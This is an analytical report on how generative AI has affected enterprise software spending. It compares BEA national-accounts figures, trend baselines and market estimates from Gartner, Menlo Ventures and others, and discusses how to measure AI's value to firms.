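# Enterprise software spending since generative AI, and how to measure what AI is worth to a firm

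## What counts as software spending, AI spending and value

Enterprise software is software that organisations buy, rent or build for their own work. It includes payroll and accounting systems, customer databases, email, design tools, security products and the programs that a company's own staff write. Gartner (2026), a research company that sells advice to buyers and sellers of technology, put worldwide spending on software at $1.25 trillion in 2025 and forecast $1.44 trillion for 2026. Part of that money now goes on generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request. Economists and finance departments want to know whether generative AI has raised what businesses spend on software. They also want to know what the AI is worth to the firms that pay for it, which higher spending does not show.

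The usual starting date for the generative AI period is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* includes a post from that day by Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, about the new interface. OpenAI's announcement (2022) made the chatbot free during a "research preview", so it brought in little or no money that December. Software spending in 2022 therefore came almost entirely before generative AI. The first full year after the release is 2023, but firms that set their 2023 budgets in the autumn of 2022 did so without ChatGPT in mind.

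### How a large firm buys software

Much business software is sold by seat licence, a subscription priced per named user. It is usually software as a service (SaaS), which the vendor runs on its own computers and the customer's staff use over the internet. According to Bain, a consultancy that advises software companies, most business software made individual employees more productive, so a price per employee was easy to understand and budget for, and the vendor's revenue grew whenever the customer hired.

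Generative AI fits this arrangement badly. PYMNTS's *AI Pushes SaaS Toward Usage-Based Pricing* gives two reasons: a customer that needs fewer workers buys fewer seats, and the vendor pays for the computing power used by every request to a model. Many vendors have therefore turned to usage-based pricing, which charges for the amount of work done. AI usage is usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that models read and write.

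A usage-based bill depends on how much employees use the tool and what they do with it, and a firm can badly misjudge that. Engineers at Uber had used up the company's AI budget for the year by April 2026, according to press reports cited in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026). Uber then capped each employee's spending on tokens at $1,500 a month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

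Buyers have not settled on one pricing model either. Futurum's *The Pricing Split* (2026), from an analyst firm whose clients include technology vendors, drew on a survey of buyers who called pricing a top criterion. For core software, they ranked per-seat pricing last of five models, at 12.6%, against 28.9% for consumption pricing. For AI products, however, Futurum found that buyers were asking for a return to per-seat pricing, which at least limits the bill by fixing the price per person.

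Firms also commission software and write their own. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, separates prepackaged, custom and "own-account" (in-house) software in *Chapter 6* (2019) of its handbook. Own-account software has no purchase price, so the BEA adds up what it cost to make, mostly the pay of programmers and systems analysts, and assumes that they spend about half their time on new or much improved software. If an AI tool let the same programmers write twice as much for the same pay, this estimate would hardly change.

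In their accounts, some firms expense certain software, charging the whole cost against the current year's profit, while others capitalise it as an asset and spread the cost over several years. The BEA treats all software purchases as investment so that the totals are consistent, but anyone comparing two companies' published accounts has to check which method each one uses.

### Which budgets pay

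The IT department's budget is a poor guide to what a company spends on software. *2026 Data Shows the Decentralization of SaaS Purchasing Continues* (Wood, 2021; updated April 2026) reports that business departments control 81% of SaaS spending, IT controls 15%, and individual employees, who buy tools and claim them on expenses, control the other 4%. These figures come from Zylo, which sells tools for managing SaaS subscriptions and has an interest in making them look hard to manage, but its dataset covers 40 million licences and more than $75 billion of spending (Zylo, 2026).

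AI money may be moving the other way, toward central technology departments. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* reports from the firm's 2026 survey that these departments increasingly hold the AI budget, and that chief information officers were notably more likely than other respondents to say the money came from existing IT budgets. Surveys may therefore disagree partly because different people answered them. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. Heads of business functions had put an average of 12% of their own budgets into AI in 2025, and roughly 11% of organisations did not know how much the function had spent on AI.

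Money for AI can also come from budgets that never paid for software before. A manager who leaves a vacancy open and buys an AI tool has moved money from labour to software. Firms also pay for AI from research budgets, sometimes heavily. Landymore, citing Axios, reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said computing cost his team far more than its employees did. His team does deep-learning research at a company that sells the chips, so it is an extreme case and doesn't indicate what an insurer or a retailer would spend.

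Net-new budget is AI money that did not come from an existing budget line. Bajarin (2026), writing for Creative Strategies, which sells technology research by subscription, reported in *The E/AI Index* on a panel of chief information and technology officers. Among them, about 28 cents of each additional dollar for AI came from growth in the IT budget. The other 72 cents came from existing software budgets, outside services, savings on headcount, cloud budgets and business departments.

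The 28 cents is not the amount by which a dollar of AI spending raises software spending, because that amount depends on where the dollar comes from. Taking it from the renewal of an old software contract doesn't change total software spending, while taking it from an outsourcing contract or from hiring raises the total by a full dollar, even though that dollar is not net-new to the firm.

### Four things that "AI spending" can mean

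A bank that pays OpenAI or Anthropic per token so that its own programs can call a model is buying model access. A law firm that subscribes to an AI research assistant is buying an AI application, often from an AI-native vendor, a company that built its product on generative AI from the start. A manufacturer whose office software gains an AI assistant at renewal is buying an AI feature inside an existing product from an incumbent vendor, a software company older than generative AI.

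Finally, "AI spending" can mean what cloud companies spend on building data centres and filling them with servers to run AI for everyone else. Ordinary firms pay for these data centres only indirectly, through the prices of what they buy.

Most AI spending goes on data centres, meaning servers and the buildings that house them. In May Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.59 trillion for 2026, including $1.43 trillion on infrastructure, $453 billion on AI software and $33 billion on AI models. Consultants and other services made up most of the rest, at $586 billion. Gartner's analyst John-David Lovelock said technology companies and the largest cloud companies had driven spending until then, and that enterprises had "yet to really flex their spending potential". In November Gartner forecast about $4 trillion for 2027, with infrastructure at 59%.

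Even with the data centres left out, the choice of definition changes the answer enormously. Set Gartner's figure for AI models against its forecast for all software in 2026 and AI comes to about 2% of the market. Use its figure for AI software and the share is about 31%. (The forecasts date from different months and their categories may not nest neatly, so these are rough ratios.)

Most of that gap comes from software with AI in it, and spending on AI is hard to count there. Gartner's table does not separate new AI applications from AI features in older products, although Gartner expected in January 2026 that enterprises would most often get AI through their existing software provider. When a provider adds an AI assistant and raises the subscription price by 10%, an analyst can count the whole subscription, only the increase, or none of it as AI spending.

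Adding the categories together risks counting the same spending more than once. The manufacturer pays its software vendor, the vendor pays a model company for tokens, the model company rents servers from a cloud company, and the cloud company has bought the chips. Spending related to one use of the assistant may appear in all four companies' accounts.

### Price and quantity

Spending is price times quantity, so its growth always splits into two parts:

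(1 + spending growth) = (1 + price growth) × (1 + quantity growth)

A hypothetical firm rents 1,000 seats of a sales program at $500 a year each, for a total of $500,000. The next year the vendor raises the price to $550 and the firm rents 1,050 seats, so it pays $577,500. The price grew by 10% and the quantity by 5%, so nominal spending, which is measured in the prices of each year, grew by 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). Real spending, which adjusts for the change in price, grew by 5%.

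But the vendor might have raised the price because it added an AI assistant that makes each seat 10% better. A statistician who adjusts for quality would then say that the price had not risen and that real spending had grown by the full 15.5%, even though the invoices are identical in both cases. The BEA makes this kind of adjustment to its price index for packaged software, and an error in the adjustment causes an error in the estimate of real spending.

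The price of model access has fallen while usage has risen. In 2023 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens of output. Models of about the same ability now cost a fraction of that, yet companies' AI bills keep rising because their usage has grown so much. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, made this point in a September session, as Estrada (2026) reported for Fortune in *McKinsey*.

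The token is also an awkward unit for price. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warned that a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same task, which makes comparisons of price per token misleading. The problem is worse with AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Hämäläinen said that the same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another. He advised tracking the cost per task, how often the agent succeeds, and how long a person needs to check its work.

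### What would have happened anyway

A rise in software spending since 2022 may have causes other than generative AI, so researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what spending would have been without it. One method is to extend the trend from before 2023 and treat any spending above it as the effect of AI. Soto and colleagues described this method for investment in computer equipment and cautioned that it becomes less reliable over time, as other changes push spending off the old trend. The same caution applies to software, where price rises or a rebound after a year of low spending could also lift spending above the trend.

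Measuring the value of AI to a firm also requires an estimate of how the firm would have done without it. Using firms without AI as the comparison introduces selection bias, because the firms and workers that take up AI already differed from those that did not. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares US public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with companies that had not. Three of the paper's five authors work at OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors. The median buyer had revenue of $2,275 million in 2024, compared with $210 million for the median non-buyer. Companies with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to buy, even after adjusting for size and industry.

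So a chart of AI users against non-users would show the users ahead even if the product had no effect. Chatterji and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as causal. Individuals also select themselves into using AI. Among the Korean workers in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), use of generative AI rose with income. A randomised trial removes this selection problem for its participants, because chance decides who gets the tool.

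### From purchase to profit

The value of AI to a firm is the profit it makes with the AI, after paying for it, minus the profit it would have made without it. A purchase adds to profit through several steps, and a gain at one step may not carry over to the next. Someone has to use what the firm bought, the use has to save time, the time saved has to turn into more or better output, and the output has to bring in revenue or cut costs.

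Firms often buy software that they don't use. SaaStr, a media and events company for the software trade, reported that Zylo's customers use 54% of their SaaS licences, and that the average organisation spends $19.8 million a year on licences it does not use. Use of AI also varies widely between firms. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites work by Dillon and colleagues on firms that were all introducing generative AI, where average use ranged from 6.3% at one firm to 75% at another.

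An AI tool saves time overall only if checking its output takes less time than the tool saves. In Hämäläinen's example, a task takes a person an hour, and checking an agent's attempt takes six minutes. Each attempt takes six minutes to check and each success saves sixty, so the agent breaks even when it succeeds one time in ten. This calculation leaves out the cost of tokens and of any mistakes the checker misses.

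How a saved hour is used depends on the worker and on the rest of the process. The worker may take on more work, do the same work more carefully, or work less hard. Even when more work gets done, it can pile up at the next stage. For example, programmers who write code faster gain the firm little if the same few colleagues must still review and test all of it. Soto and colleagues suggest that such bottlenecks may be one reason why experiments find clear gains on tasks while productivity statistics for whole industries show little change. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) also reported larger effects in experiments than in labour force surveys and administrative records, where effects were modest, but it predates the agents that firms now use.

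More output does not necessarily mean more profit, because competitors with the same tools may cut their prices, which passes the gain to customers. AI vendors also take a share. Hämäläinen said that they were keeping some of the savings from cheaper models as higher margins.

A gain from AI can also show up in a firm's accounts when nobody has recorded any hours saved. The technology officers on Bajarin's panel reported lower spending on outside services and slower hiring before any large cut in staff. Those savings come from contracts the firm did not renew and jobs it did not fill, so the firm has to estimate what it would otherwise have spent to put a figure on them.

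## National accounts: business investment in software before and after 2022

The US national accounts include an estimate of business investment in software for every year since 1959. Investment rose from $601 billion in 2022 to about $755 billion in 2025, or 7.9% a year. It had grown faster, at 10.3% a year, between 2019 and 2022, when firms had hardly any generative AI to buy. Growth picked up in 2025, but these figures show no general surge in software spending after ChatGPT. They also leave out much of what firms now pay for AI and don't separate the AI they do include from other software.

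### What the BEA counts as software investment

In 2024 American businesses and nonprofit institutions invested $693 billion in software. Prepackaged software, which a vendor sells in much the same form to many customers, came to $334.6 billion in the BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products by Type*. Software that firms wrote for themselves came to $97.4 billion in the BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. That leaves about $261 billion for custom software, which an outside supplier writes for one customer.

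The BEA estimates investment in prepackaged and custom software from sellers' reported receipts rather than buyers' reported spending, according to its *Private Fixed Investment* (2019). The Census Bureau collects these receipts in most detail every five years, in its Economic Census, and in less detail in annual and quarterly surveys. When a quarter's receipts are not yet available, BEA staff use judgement to extend the series. An early figure may therefore rest partly on an assumption that the old trend continued, which could make a break in the trend harder to detect.

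Investment in in-house software grew by about 10% a year in 2022 and 2023, then by 4.7% in 2024. The BEA estimates this investment from programmers' pay, so the slowdown does not show that firms got less new software. If AI let a firm write the same programs with fewer programmers, its measured investment would fall.

### Where subscriptions and tokens go

The BEA counts a copy of a program as an investment if a business uses it in production and it lasts at least a year. Most other purchases that go into production, such as electricity or office cleaning, count as intermediate consumption, which roughly means running costs. Tokens belong in this category, because a firm uses them up as soon as a model has processed or generated them.

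SaaS is harder to classify, since a customer may use the same program for ten years without owning a copy. According to Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) in *Is Software Eating the World?*, statisticians usually treat subscriptions, access to AI models and rented computing power as intermediate consumption. When a firm builds an AI product, they are likely to count as investment only the software that the firm commissions or develops itself. The US figures probably separate investment from intermediate consumption less cleanly, because the BEA starts from sellers' receipts and many vendors sell both licences and subscriptions.

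Suppose an insurer that paid $1 million a year for licences to run software on its own computers switches to a cloud subscription and tokens that cost $1.5 million a year. Its software spending has risen by half, but under the usual treatment its software investment has fallen by $1 million. The servers behind the subscription still count as investment by the cloud company that owns them.

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for national statisticians, now treats a software licence of a year or more as the customer's asset, even if the software runs in the cloud. Some SaaS contracts could therefore move from running costs to investment. Bontadini and colleagues point out that the new rule still does not cover pay-as-you-go access to AI models or ordinary subscriptions to them, which are the fastest-growing part of AI spending in the cloud.

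Their own proposal is to treat such payments as rent on capital that the customer uses but does not own, which they call shadow capital:

payments for AI services = rental price of AI capital × amount of AI capital used

Suppose a hypothetical industry pays $20 billion in wages, earns $2 billion from AI-related assets it owns and spends $1 billion on cloud AI services. In the accounts, its income from AI capital is 10% of its wage bill. Including the $1 billion as income from shadow capital raises that to 15%. The accounts record the $1 billion as income of the technology companies that sold the services, so total capital income in the economy is about right, but AI looks more concentrated in the technology industry than it is. A researcher who used the accounts to track the spread of AI to insurers and retailers would underestimate it.

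Some of these payments are investment even by the ordinary definition. A firm may rent computing power to adapt an AI model to its own records and then use the adapted model for years. Although the firm is billed for a service, the adapted model is an asset, and Bontadini and colleagues argue that statisticians should record it as one.

The direct purchases of AI missing from the US figure were still fairly small in 2025. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that access to AI models brought in about $20 billion worldwide that year and AI applications another $19 billion, some of it from consumers. Even if all $39 billion had come from American businesses and the BEA had counted none of it, the omission would be about 5% of US software investment. Leaving out ordinary SaaS could lower the measured level of investment much more, but the omission of AI will grow as firms buy more tokens.

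Soto and colleagues note that the national accounts have no line for AI investment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that this investment is spread across broad categories such as computer equipment, software, research and IT services. Statistical agencies do not regularly collect data on what firms pay for AI. In their surveys, they usually ask whether a firm uses AI, or they combine AI with other software services.

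### Spending before and after ChatGPT

In current dollars, software investment was $447 billion in 2019, $601 billion in 2022, $645 billion in 2023 and $693 billion in 2024, according to the BEA's *Private fixed investment*. Growth was fastest before ChatGPT, at 11.5% in 2021 and 12.7% in 2022, then slowed to 7.3% in 2023 and 7.5% in 2024. The BEA's four quarterly figures for 2025 average $755 billion, 8.9% more than in 2024. Spending in the last quarter of 2025 was 10% higher than in the last quarter of 2024.

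To estimate how much of this generative AI added, an analyst can extend the earlier trend as a baseline, carrying a growth rate from before ChatGPT forward three years from 2022:

baseline for 2025 = $601 billion × (1 + annual growth rate)³

Software investment was $755 billion in 2025. If it had grown after 2022 at its 2012–2019 rate of 7.4% a year, it would have reached $744 billion, and at its 2019–2022 rate of 10.3% a year, it would have reached $808 billion. Generative AI may therefore have raised software spending a little if 2012–2019 is the baseline, but spending has fallen short of the trend if the baseline is 2019–2022.

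Neither period is clearly the right baseline. The years from 2019 to 2022 include the pandemic, when remote work and online trade may have raised software spending temporarily, so few people would expect that pace to last. If the baseline is an earlier period that leaves out the pandemic, the result depends on the year it starts.

| Period that supplies the growth rate | Growth per year | Baseline for 2025 | Actual spending minus baseline |
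|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2019 | 7.9% | $754 billion | +$1 billion |
| 2012–2019 | 7.4% | $744 billion | +$11 billion |
| 2015–2019 | 9.1% | $780 billion | −$25 billion |
| 2019–2022 | 10.3% | $808 billion | −$53 billion |

Starting in 2010 instead of 2012 reduces the apparent effect of AI to almost zero, and starting in 2015 makes it negative. All three starting years are defensible.

The estimate also depends on the year the projection starts. Growth of 7.4% a year from 2019, instead of from 2022, would have brought spending to $685 billion in 2025, $70 billion less than the actual figure. Spending was already $47 billion above this projection in 2022, so about two-thirds of the excess existed before firms could buy much generative AI.

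Revisions could also change the answer. All these amounts predate 30 September 2026, when the BEA was due to begin publishing new estimates for every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026. According to the BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the Census Bureau has merged several annual surveys into a new one. These include the Service Annual Survey, the BEA's usual source for software sellers' receipts between Economic Censuses. The new survey's detailed results for 2023 came too late for the 2025 update, so the estimates used here for the years after 2022 probably relied more heavily on quarterly data. The $11 billion gap is only 1.5% of software investment in 2025, so a modest revision could erase or double it.

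### Falling official prices and rising bills

Real software investment, measured in 2017 prices, rose 11%, from $772 billion in 2024 to $858 billion in 2025, according to the BEA's *Real gross domestic product*. In current dollars it rose 8.9%, which implies that software prices fell by about 2%.

In the BEA's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*, inflation-adjusted software investment grew at an annual rate of 26.6% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 3.6% in the third. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Spending in current dollars grew at about 11% in both quarters. The inflation-adjusted rates differed because the software price index in the BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* fell at an annual rate of 12% in the second quarter and rose at a rate of 7.1% in the third.

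| Quarter | Spending in current dollars (annual rate) | Price index (annual rate) | Real investment (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | +9.2% | −8.1% | +18.8% |
| Q2 2025 | +11.4% | −12.0% | +26.6% |
| Q3 2025 | +10.9% | +7.1% | +3.6% |
| Q4 2025 | +8.7% | +3.7% | +4.8% |
| Q1 2026 | about +7.6% | −11.7% | +21.9% |

The clearest case is the first quarter of 2026, when real investment grew at a rate of 21.9%. Together with the price index, that figure implies that spending in current dollars grew at a rate of only 7.6%, to about $796 billion. That was slower growth than in any quarter of 2025. The 7.6% is approximate because the price change comes from the BEA's first estimate and the real growth from its second.

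Buyers report that vendors are raising prices, but a customer's bill can go up while the official price falls, because the BEA adjusts its index for quality. The index also covers custom and in-house software, while many of the price rises buyers report are on subscriptions, which may not be in the investment figures.

That might explain a fall of 2% over a year, but not a fall at a rate of 12% in the spring followed by a rise at a rate of 7% in the summer. Vendors' prices and the quality of their products are unlikely to change direction that quickly, so the swings more likely come from the data and methods behind the index. The BEA planned to improve its measure of software prices in September 2026 by including prices for hosted software, but the change it announced was for consumers' purchases. The figures in current dollars are a safer guide to whether firms are spending more.

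Official statistics may also be wrong in the opposite direction. Bontadini and colleagues argue that no official index captures how fast the price of AI has fallen for a given level of ability. If so, the quantity of AI that firms use has grown faster than the statistics show, even where they include the spending.

Adjusting for prices also changes the result of the baseline example, from a small positive effect in current dollars to a negative one in real terms. Real software investment grew by 9.5% a year from 2012 to 2019, according to the BEA's quarterly levels. Had it continued to grow at that rate from 2022, it would have reached $886 billion in 2025, in 2017 prices. Actual investment was $858 billion, or $28 billion less.

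### Estimates that treat software as AI

Because the accounts do not separate AI from other software, some economists use software investment as a stand-in for AI. Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond (2026) do this in *AI and the rise of software investment*, an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that produces the official productivity figures. They compare the 2007–2019 business cycle with 2019–2024 and find that software investment accelerated more than investment in research or artistic works. They suggest that the rapid growth in software investment from 2021 to 2024 may be one sign of growing AI use.

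Their main example is the publishing industry, which includes software companies as well as publishers of books and newspapers. It more than doubled its investment in prepackaged and in-house software in 2022. But ChatGPT came out only a month before the year ended, so generative AI cannot have caused much of the jump. Software companies also make software themselves, so their investment is a poor guide to what a hospital or a bank was buying.

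The wider comparison has the same problem, because the acceleration came before ChatGPT. In the BEA's figures, software investment grew by 6.7% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 9.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, which agrees with the article. But within the later period, growth was 10.3% a year up to 2022 and 7.4% a year afterwards. Maharaj and colleagues use "AI" to mean more than generative AI, and older forms of machine learning may have contributed to growth in 2021 and 2022. Their article has no figures that would separate that contribution from investment in ordinary software.

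In a Federal Reserve note, Soto and colleagues estimate how much AI-related investment has added to US GDP growth. They add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers, because the United States imports much of its AI hardware and imports do not count towards GDP. They find that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, with software and computers adding the most. The net contribution varied considerably from quarter to quarter, and they do not summarise it as a single percentage.

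Leaving out a small correction for compounding, they calculate the contribution of each category like this:

contribution = category's share of GDP × 4 × its real growth in the quarter

Software investment is about 2.4% of US GDP. In the second quarter of 2025 it grew by 6.1% in real terms, adding about 0.6 percentage points to the annual rate of GDP growth (0.024 × 4 × 6.1). In the third quarter it grew by 0.9% and added about 0.1 points. Before adjusting for prices, firms' spending grew at nearly the same pace in both quarters, so the estimated contribution fell mainly because of instability in the software price index.

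It also counts all software investment as AI-related, including payroll systems and tax programs. Software added 0.32 percentage points to GDP growth in both 2021 and 2022 and 0.16 points in 2023, according to the September 2024 version of the BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*. If these figures measured AI, it would have contributed twice as much in each of the two years before businesses could buy ChatGPT as in the year after. Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of categories rests on strong assumptions and that economists have not agreed on how to identify AI investment in national statistics.

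The choice of categories can change the result greatly. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the Dutch bank ING, Knightley (2026) compared several using growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Technology investment accounted for 50% of GDP growth when it included all information-processing equipment, software and data centres. The share fell to 44% when computers were the only equipment counted, and to 36% when net imports were also subtracted. After a small allowance for technology spending unrelated to AI, Knightley put AI's contribution at about a third.

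That allowance looks too small for software. Knightley assumes that AI is responsible for most of the increase in software spending. Between 2022 and 2025 annual spending rose by $154 billion, but at the 7.4% growth rate of 2012–2019 it would have risen by $143 billion anyway. On that baseline, AI and anything else new account for only about 7% of the increase. Some AI spending may have replaced spending on other software, so AI's share of what firms bought could be larger than 7%. But an estimate of AI's contribution to growth should include only the spending that AI added to the total.

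Knightley's assumption is much more plausible for computers. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, report that investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Software investment grew more slowly but contributed about as much to investment growth in the first half of that year, because firms invest roughly three times as much in software as in computers.

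Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, conclude that AI already has a material effect on official US productivity figures. They attribute half of the growth in output per hour to software products and software research. But the productivity acceleration they link to software began after 2017, about five years before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can explain at most the later part of it.

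The AI investment boom is still mostly in equipment. Annual spending on information-processing equipment and software rose by $251 billion between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the BEA's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*, and software accounted for only about $70 billion of that. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in this equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to first estimates reported by the Associated Press in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). The software figure is close to the average real growth of software investment in the seven years before the pandemic. In November, the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because investment had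 been stronger than first estimated.

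## Market estimates and vendors' reported revenue

Market research firms add up what vendors sell, so their totals include the subscriptions and tokens that statisticians usually treat as running costs. Gartner (2026) estimates that worldwide software spending rose by 13.9% in 2025, well above the 8.9% growth the BEA recorded for US software investment. Estimates of spending on AI vary far more, with those published in 2025 ranging from $37 billion to about $1.5 trillion for that year.

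### Gartner's software totals

Gartner estimates its totals mainly by analyzing the sales of more than a thousand vendors, so they leave out the software that firms write for themselves, which the BEA includes. Gartner also counts worldwide sales in US dollars, so a fall in the dollar can raise its totals even if no customer buys more. Because of these differences, 13.9% and 8.9% could both be right.

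In July 2026, Gartner estimated software spending in 2025 at $1,271 billion. This is the closest figure to an actual total because it was made after the year ended. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) had forecast $1,244 billion and growth of only 11.9%. The two releases imply nearly the same total for 2024 ($1,112 billion in the October release and $1,116 billion in the July one), so almost all of the revision came from a higher estimate for 2025.

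Gartner's growth forecast for 2026 has moved less. It began at 15.2% in October 2025. Gartner cut it to 14.7% in February (Gartner, 2026), then raised it to 15.1% in April and 15.5% in July. By October 2026 it was back at 15.2%, according to the table that Gibson (2026) reproduced in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*. The forecast in dollars still rose from $1,433 billion to $1,464 billion, because Gartner now applies the same growth rate to a higher 2025 total. Gartner expects growth of 14.6% in 2027.

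A year ago these forecasts showed growth accelerating sharply, from 11.9% in 2025 to 15.2% in 2026. Gartner has since revised its 2025 figure by two percentage points, which reduces the acceleration to 1.3 points. Another revision of that size could eliminate it.

None of these years comes before ChatGPT, and Gartner's press releases are a poor source for a before-and-after comparison. Each release gives growth for only two years, and the full database goes to paying clients. An analyst could combine the growth rates from releases going back to 2018, but those rates would not reflect Gartner's later revisions. Gartner also changes its categories, adding a separate line for rented computing infrastructure between its October 2025 and July 2026 tables. The BEA revises its back years along with the new ones, so its series is the safer test of whether growth after 2022 was unusual.

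### Menlo's estimate of enterprise AI

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, publishes the best-known estimate of what enterprises spend on generative AI. It owns stakes in Anthropic and in OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, so it has an interest in showing that demand is strong.

*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, based on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers and a model of the market. Of this, $19 billion went to applications, $12.5 billion to model access through APIs (interfaces by which one program calls another), $4 billion to model training, and $1.5 billion to tools for storing data and connecting it to models. The total excludes chips, cloud companies' revenue from running models, and AI features built into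 existing software. A manufacturer whose office software gained an AI assistant at renewal might therefore have added nothing to the total.

The survey alone could not produce a market total. To estimate each AI laboratory's share of spending on models, for example, Menlo asked respondents how much of their AI work ran on each model. It then weighted the answers by the scale of each firm's application and compared the results with published financial figures. The estimate depends partly on those figures, so it is not an independent check on the laboratories' reported revenue.

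Menlo published a much larger estimate in November 2026, when *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) reported that enterprise spending on AI had reached $176.8 billion by September. The polling company Morning Consult had surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper. Together the respondents controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (SaaStr, 2026). That is only a little over 2% of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on how Menlo extrapolates to the rest of the market.

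The new report also lowered the figures for earlier years:

| Year | December 2025 report | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2024 | $11.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 2025 | $37 billion | $33 billion |

Menlo took $4 billion off its 2025 estimate, probably because it now counts only "deployment" spending, meaning money spent on using AI, and reports model development separately. Its earlier report had assigned exactly $4 billion to model training. Menlo had narrowed its definition before. Its first two annual reports included inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, but its $11.5 billion figure for 2024 did not.

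The restatement lowered the spending estimates but raised estimated growth in 2025 from 3.2-fold to 3.9-fold. Menlo left its 2023 estimate unchanged at $1.7 billion, so either firms spent almost nothing on training that year, or the series uses a wider definition for 2023 than for later years.

The narrower definition suits a study of enterprise software better, because AI laboratories do most of the spending on training. Menlo estimates that spending on model development was running at $102.5 billion a year in 2026, so including it would have raised the latest total to about $279 billion.

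### A yearly rate, not a year's spending

The $176.8 billion is a run rate, the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) warns against treating it as money already spent. SaaStr made a similar mistake in writing that enterprises would spend $176.8 billion in 2026.

When spending grows this quickly, the difference between its current yearly rate and the year's total is large. If firms spent $33 billion in 2025, and their spending grew by the same percentage every month from January 2025 until it reached a yearly rate of $176.8 billion in mid-September 2026, it grew by about 13% a month. Firms would then have spent roughly $86 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If that growth continued through December, the total for the year would be about $142 billion, or 4.3 times the 2025 total.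 Menlo's comparison, which uses the September yearly rate, gives 5.4 times.

The calculation assumes that the $33 billion is a calendar-year total. Menlo's December report supports this by describing its figure as what companies spent in 2025, but every year in the series has also been described as annualised. If the $33 billion is also a run rate, from late 2025, the 5.4-fold rise took less than a year.

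Most firms' AI spending grew much less than the total. The average respondent in Menlo's 2026 survey spent 4.7 times as much as the year before, while the median respondent spent 2.2 times as much, so a small group of heavy spenders pulled up the average. The share of enterprises paying for AI rose only from 55% to 65%.

Menlo estimates that three sellers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, receive 69% of deployment spending, up from 50% a year earlier. Applications account for $77.3 billion of the $176.8 billion, including $34 billion for coding tools and $25 billion for chatbots and general assistants.

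### Why estimates for 2025 differ so widely

In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) tried to explain the gap between Menlo's $37 billion and Gartner's $1.478 trillion. Dubach also added up the AI revenue of 68 vendors and used an estimate from IDC, which, like Gartner, sells market data to the technology industry.

| Estimate for 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo, November 2026 | $33 billion | Enterprises' use of generative AI |
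| Menlo, December 2025 | $37 billion | The same, plus model training |
| Dubach's vendor total | $100–135 billion | AI revenue of 68 vendors, including yearly rates from early 2026 |
| IDC | $307 billion | AI software, services and hardware sold together to organisations |
| Gartner, September 2025 | $1.478 trillion | All AI spending, including phones, computers and data centres |
| Gartner, May 2026 | $1.765 trillion | All AI spending, revised |

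Hardware is the largest source of the gap. Gartner's September 2025 figure included $389 billion for devices with AI features and $268 billion for servers designed to run AI. Gartner counts the full price of each device. In Dubach's example, a $1,200 phone whose camera has an AI filter adds $1,200 to Gartner's total and nothing to IDC's. Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, said that buyers do not choose these devices specifically for their AI.

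In May 2026 Gartner put AI infrastructure at $976 billion for 2025, more than half of its revised total. Many of the servers go into cloud companies' data centres, and other firms pay for them later through their cloud and software bills. A total that includes both the servers and those bills therefore counts the cloud companies' costs as well as the revenue meant to recover them.

Higher prices account for some of the spending on hardware too. Gartner said in October 2026 that demand from data centres had more than doubled the price of memory chips over twelve months, and that the increase was spreading to servers and computers.

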